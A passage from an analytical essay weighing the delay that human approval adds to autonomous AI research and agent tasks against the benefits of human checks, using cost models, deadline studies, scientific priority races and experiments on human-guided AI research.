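The cycle time and step duration both cancel out. For drug development, *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development* uses a cost of capital of 8.1% a year, which is roughly the return that investors give up while they wait. At that rate, ten week-long relays reduce the value by 1.5%, whether the steps between them take a minute or a year.

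The two calculations give different results because they assume different uses for the time an autonomous system saves. In a fixed period, the system uses a saved hour to do more steps, and an hour is enough for 360 searches but only 1/72 of a three-day experiment. If the number of steps is fixed, the system finishes an hour sooner. *The Novelty Bottleneck* draws a similar contrast between Amdahl's law and Gustafson's law, which describes doing a bigger job in the same time.

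In practice the ratio matters more than the second calculation suggests, because investigations with short steps usually need more of them. Suppose two investigations would each take 30 days without a relay. One consists of ten three-day experiments and the other of 259,200 ten-second searches. The attentive person delays the first by 14 minutes and the second by 252 days. In general, an investigation that would take time T has n = T/c steps, so the delay is

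nr = T × r/c

and the ratio is back. Step duration drops out only when the investigations have the same number of steps.

### When extra steps add little

The 89% loss for the search loop assumes that the 300th search is worth as much as the third. Usually the early searches find the main facts and the later ones fill gaps. As an illustration, let the value of a search session grow as ln(1 + steps), so each search adds less than the one before.

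| Who relays for an hour | Searches | Searches lost | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 360 | – | – |
| The attentive person | 38 | 89% | 38% |
| The person who comes and goes | 1 | 99.7% | 88% |

Over an eight-hour day, the attentive person would still cut the number of searches by 89%, from 2,880 to 306, but the loss of value falls to 28%. When there are many steps, the value lost is close to the logarithm of the slowdown, ln(9.4) or about 2.2 units, however long the session lasts. The total value keeps growing as the session goes on, so the loss becomes a smaller share of it.

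Nobody seems to have measured how the value of an AI's searches grows, and some work has no value until it is finished. If a proof needs 200 attempts of ten seconds each, an autonomous system finishes in 33 minutes and a system with the attentive relay in 5.2 hours. After one hour, the relayed system has made 38 attempts and has no proof.

Diminishing returns are also easy to confuse with impatience. *Why wait?* points out that they affect how fast a reward grows, but that observers often mistake them for discounting. A manager who stops a search early may want the answer now, or may expect little from more searching. Only an impatient manager would pay much to remove a relay's delay.

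### Hours and percentages

A person who makes a five-minute task take nine times as long adds 40 minutes. If the task is due next week, probably nobody will notice. But adding 10% to a two-year drug programme delays the drug by about ten weeks.

According to *Association for Human Pharmacology in the Pharmaceutical Industry conference 2022*, Graham Wylie of the Medical Research Network estimated that developing a drug costs about $29 million a year. At that rate, ten weeks cost about $5.6 million. A programme may spend less while it waits for an answer, but the figure leaves out lost sales and the patients who go without the drug. However, with only three phases of trials and one decision per phase, each decision would have to wait more than three weeks to cause a ten-week delay.

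Many organisations accept delays in the tasks they give to AI. In the survey for *Measuring Agents in Production*, 66% of deployed agents could take minutes or longer to respond, and 17% had no set limit. Fifteen of the 20 systems studied in detail could run in the background, some in hourly or overnight batches. The other five, including voice agents, had to respond in real time.

These data are from 2025, when developers may have chosen tasks that suited slow agents. The limits also apply to the whole response. Ten relayed steps at 84 seconds each add 14 minutes, which could be too long for a user willing to wait five minutes.

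### Deadlines

In *Time-Critical Action*, Horvitz and Seiver (2013) distinguish urgency, where every moment of delay loses some value, from a deadline, where delay loses little or no value until a certain moment and then a great deal. Often nobody knows exactly when the deadline will fall. Their measure, the expected cost of delayed action, is the value of the best action taken now minus the value of the best action taken later.

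They applied the measure to accident victims, to help paramedics decide whom to take to hospital first. A person with ten AI requests waiting could use the same measure to start with the ones losing value fastest instead of the oldest.

A delay can also change which action is best. *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty* (2013) presents a model in which a decision-maker must be more certain before taking an action that would achieve less. If a treatment becomes less effective during an hour's delay, evidence that would have justified it at the start may no longer be enough.

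As with Swift's 20-minute limit, the average delay doesn't show how many deadlines a system will miss. *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026) describes a simulated conveyor on which a controller had 400 milliseconds to judge each part. A constant delay of up to 380 milliseconds caused no extra loss. But when the delay was nominally 360 milliseconds and varied by 50 either way, the controller was late for 30.4% of parts, and human waits vary far more.

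The loss is worse if the most useful answers take longest. In *Late but Valuable*, Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026) asked the language model Claude Haiku 5.5 to accept or reject simulated laboratory samples. If its answer came late, the software rejected the sample automatically. They replayed 1,200 decisions with a deadline of 2.1 seconds. When the model reasoned before answering, its late answers would have been worth about five times as much as its on-time ones. The model had reasoned longest about samples where its answer differed most in value from automatic rejection.

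The experiment involved no people, but people may well behave similarly, approving routine requests at once and leaving difficult ones for later. Suppose a person answers half of an AI's requests in time, and those answers are worth 0.05 each, while the late ones would have been worth 0.35 each if they had arrived in time. The AI then gets only an eighth of the value it would have gotten if every answer had been on time.

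High output can hide this problem. When Barazandeh and colleagues raised the number of simultaneous requests to another model from 8 to 56, its total output tripled, but the share of its reasoned answers that met a 45-second deadline fell from 79.2% to 1.4%. Similarly, a person who relays for many AI systems could answer more requests in total but answer nearly all of them late.

### Races

In a race, a delay matters only if a rival finishes during it. The expected loss is the chance of that happening multiplied by the difference in value between finishing first and second. In high-frequency trading, that difference can be the whole value of the trade.

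Scientists often think of their own races the same way. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, tested this with the Protein Data Bank, an archive of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Researchers deposit a structure there before publication, and the archive keeps it hidden until the paper appears. This let Hill and Stein find 1,611 cases in which separate teams had finished the same structure without seeing each other's work.

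The paper published second was almost 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal and received 21% fewer citations. It still received 44% of the two papers' combined citations. Structural biologists who answered a survey had expected the second paper to receive 59% fewer citations.

They also overestimated how often it happens, putting the chance of a rival publishing first, between submission and publication, at 27% when the data showed about 3%. The archive usually keeps a structure private for two to six months. If a relay delayed a project by about that long and added a similar 3% risk, the expected loss would be about 0.6% of the paper's citations.

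Other scientists lose even less than the team does, because they get the structure from the winner on the same day either way. But in a field where each team works on a different problem, no rival will publish the result, so everyone waits for it.

### What the person's time costs

Wang and colleagues' model of agents that share a person includes four costs: the AI's searches, the interruption each question causes, the time the person spends answering, and delay. Each task has its own delay weight, so an hour's wait counts for more if the decision is holding up a purchase.

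The time a person spends handling steps depends on the number of steps, and hardly at all on how long each step lasts. At two minutes each, eighty approvals take 2.7 hours. Those hours are spread over eight months if the steps are three-day experiments run in series, but they fill an afternoon if the steps are searches.

Handling steps is only part of the human work. In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Jacky Liang models a task as E small decisions. In a fraction ν of them, the AI can't guess what the person wants. The person has to specify those decisions, check the output, correct errors and divide the task into pieces:

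H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

H is the total human effort, and the three c terms are the effort per decision for checking, correcting and dividing. A task twice as large therefore takes twice the effort. Liang's simulations used tasks in which 30% of the decisions were new to the AI. A more capable AI that could correct itself reduced the effort per decision from 0.84 units to 0.36, but total effort still grew in proportion to the size of the task.

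Liang acknowledges that this proportionality follows almost directly from the assumptions. There are five of them, and each could fail.

| Assumption | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|
| Decisions are roughly independent | One general instruction can settle many of them |
| Each decision is either new or routine | Partly predictable decisions need less effort, but the total still grows with the task |
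| Checking means inspecting the output | Automatic tests can replace much of the inspection |
| The person knows in advance what they want | Exploratory work needs more human involvement, because the person decides along the way |
| The AI doesn't learn during the task | Human effort can grow much more slowly than the task |

The model covers only thinking. Liang explicitly leaves out waits for laboratory work, trials and regulators, and treats them as a separate bottleneck. Most of the effort in the formula would remain even if the AI took every step itself, because someone would still have to say what they wanted and check the result.

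A relay's delay can matter less when reading the results takes much longer than finding them. Lotz and Wenzel (2026) observe in *Research with AI Agents* that a ten-minute AI literature search may return 10 to 50 references, which the researcher still has to read. When a person relayed the 80 searches for a report, they took 80 minutes instead of 20. If the researcher then needs two working days to read the sources, the extra hour makes the whole job only about 6% longer.

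### What people add

A person who checks an AI's work can improve the result enough to make up for the delay. The need for checks grows with the number of steps, because small errors accumulate. Liang calculates that an AI that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time. To keep each stretch of work at least 80% reliable, somebody has to check it every 22 steps. In the search loop, checking that often takes about as little time as approving 20 searches at once.

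The best evidence that human decisions improve research by AI comes from economics. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) had AI agents produce complete studies from four large datasets. In one version, the agents worked from start to finish without human approval. In the other, fixed programs prepared the data and ran the statistics, and a person decided which question to study, whether the method could answer it, and whether to publish. Three experts who didn't know which version had produced the results found critical failures in 72% of the unsupervised runs and 16% of the others.

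The structured version had both people and fixed programs, so the main comparison can't separate their effects. A further 80 runs tested the two separately, with these failure rates:

| | With human decisions | Without human decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed programs | 20% | 35% |
| Programs written by the AI | 45% | 70% |

Adding people reduced the failure rate by 25 percentage points when the AI wrote its own programs and by 15 points when it didn't. People therefore account for roughly 30% to 50% of the total drop in the failure rate from 70% to 20%. Each figure comes from only 20 runs, so the 15-point difference is three runs and could easily be chance.

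Zhu, Wang and Zhang also counted a run as a success if the person refused to publish a flawed study. This probably explains why only 16% of the structured runs counted as failures, although 35% had no credible way to separate cause from coincidence. A refusal is valuable because it prevents a false claim, but it doesn't produce a sound study.

They didn't record how long people took over their decisions, but the failure rates can show how long they could afford to take. A relay increases the number of successful runs per hour if

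success rate with the person / success rate without > slowdown

With fixed programs, people raised the success rate from 65% to 80%, a ratio of 1.23. A run takes 20 to 25 minutes. If that excludes the waits, the three decisions can add about five minutes in total, or 1.7 minutes each, before the waiting loses more successful runs than the person's help adds. The attentive person takes 84 seconds per decision, which is just fast enough. The person who comes and goes would make each run about seven times as long.

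This calculation counts only the time lost to a failed run, so it would understate the person's value if somebody acted on the failed study.

More human involvement doesn't always produce better work. *AutoResearchClaw* compares seven levels of involvement on the same ten research topics. Without human help, the system produced two papers that met the standard for acceptance. It produced five when a person approved every stage, and also five when a person gave approval at only three points. The best version produced seven, with a person helping to form hypotheses and design experiments at six important points, which is much more than a relay does. With only ten topics, differences of two or three papers are only suggestive.

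Good advice can also save steps. *RSI-Master* (2026) describes a test in which agents tried to improve a model's score on a mathematics competition. After the agents had worked alone for their full 12 hours, the score was still 23.33%. An expert then studied the results and suggested a new direction, and the continued run reached 26.67% within 1.65 hours. The gain is equivalent to one more problem out of thirty, in a single run, so it may have been luck. But if the advice was responsible, it would have been worth waiting even several hours for.

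### Delay as one term in a sum

Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence*, argue that developers should build AI systems that work with people before they aim for full autonomy. To weigh the objection that people slow AI down, they use a formula for a system's usefulness:

U = V × S − C_h − C_e

V is the value of a successful task, S is the share of tasks that succeed, C_h is the cost of the people involved, and C_e is the cost of errors. Delay may reduce V, but a person can make up for it by raising S or lowering C_e. Zou and colleagues accept that some tasks can't wait, but they think a slight delay is acceptable for many complex tasks, especially if the AI does most of the work alone and asks for help only at critical points.

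Their argument is compatible with the claim about step lengths. When steps are short and numerous, a relay at every step reduces V more, so the person has to contribute more through the other terms.

The usual reply is that a person's help is worth less as models improve. Suppose a successful task is worth $100 and the person costs $5. If the person raises the success rate from 65% to 80%, the expected gain is $15, three times the cost. If a better model succeeds 95% of the time alone and 97% with the person, the expected gain is $2, which is less than the person costs even if they cause no delay. Zou and colleagues concede much of this, since they expect the best level of human involvement to fall as AI improves.

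Some recent results support the reply. In *PaperClaw* (2026), research papers from an autonomous run and a human-guided one both scored 7.0, although on different topics. Guidance helped mainly when a run stalled. One autonomous run stalled and scored 3.0. In *Pando* (2026), an agent worked for 25.5 hours and received 22 human inputs, none of which pointed it to any of its nine breakthroughs. But one suggestion to try something radical ended a long series of minor changes, and several inputs restarted the agent after interruptions.

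*Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems* (2026), a case study of agents working on a telecom company's search problem, found that the agents often needed "babysitting". A person who restarts a stuck agent has to be available but doesn't have to approve its steps.

The economics study suggests how the balance might change. The structured version helped most with a population register from Qing-dynasty China, which was probably rare in the model's training data. Failures fell from 88% to 16% on that register, compared with 64% to 20% on a well-known Chinese survey of retirement. If more datasets are familiar to a better model, the benefit of structure should shrink. However, the gain was larger on the UK Biobank, the most widely published of the four datasets, than on the retirement survey, so the pattern isn't consistent.

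The cost of errors may not fall as quickly as their number, because people tend to give a more capable AI more important work. Suppose a failure of the $100 task also does $1,000 of damage. Raising the success rate from 95% to 97% then saves another $20 on average, and the person is worth $17 more than they cost. Removing the person would make sense only if the delay cost more than $17.
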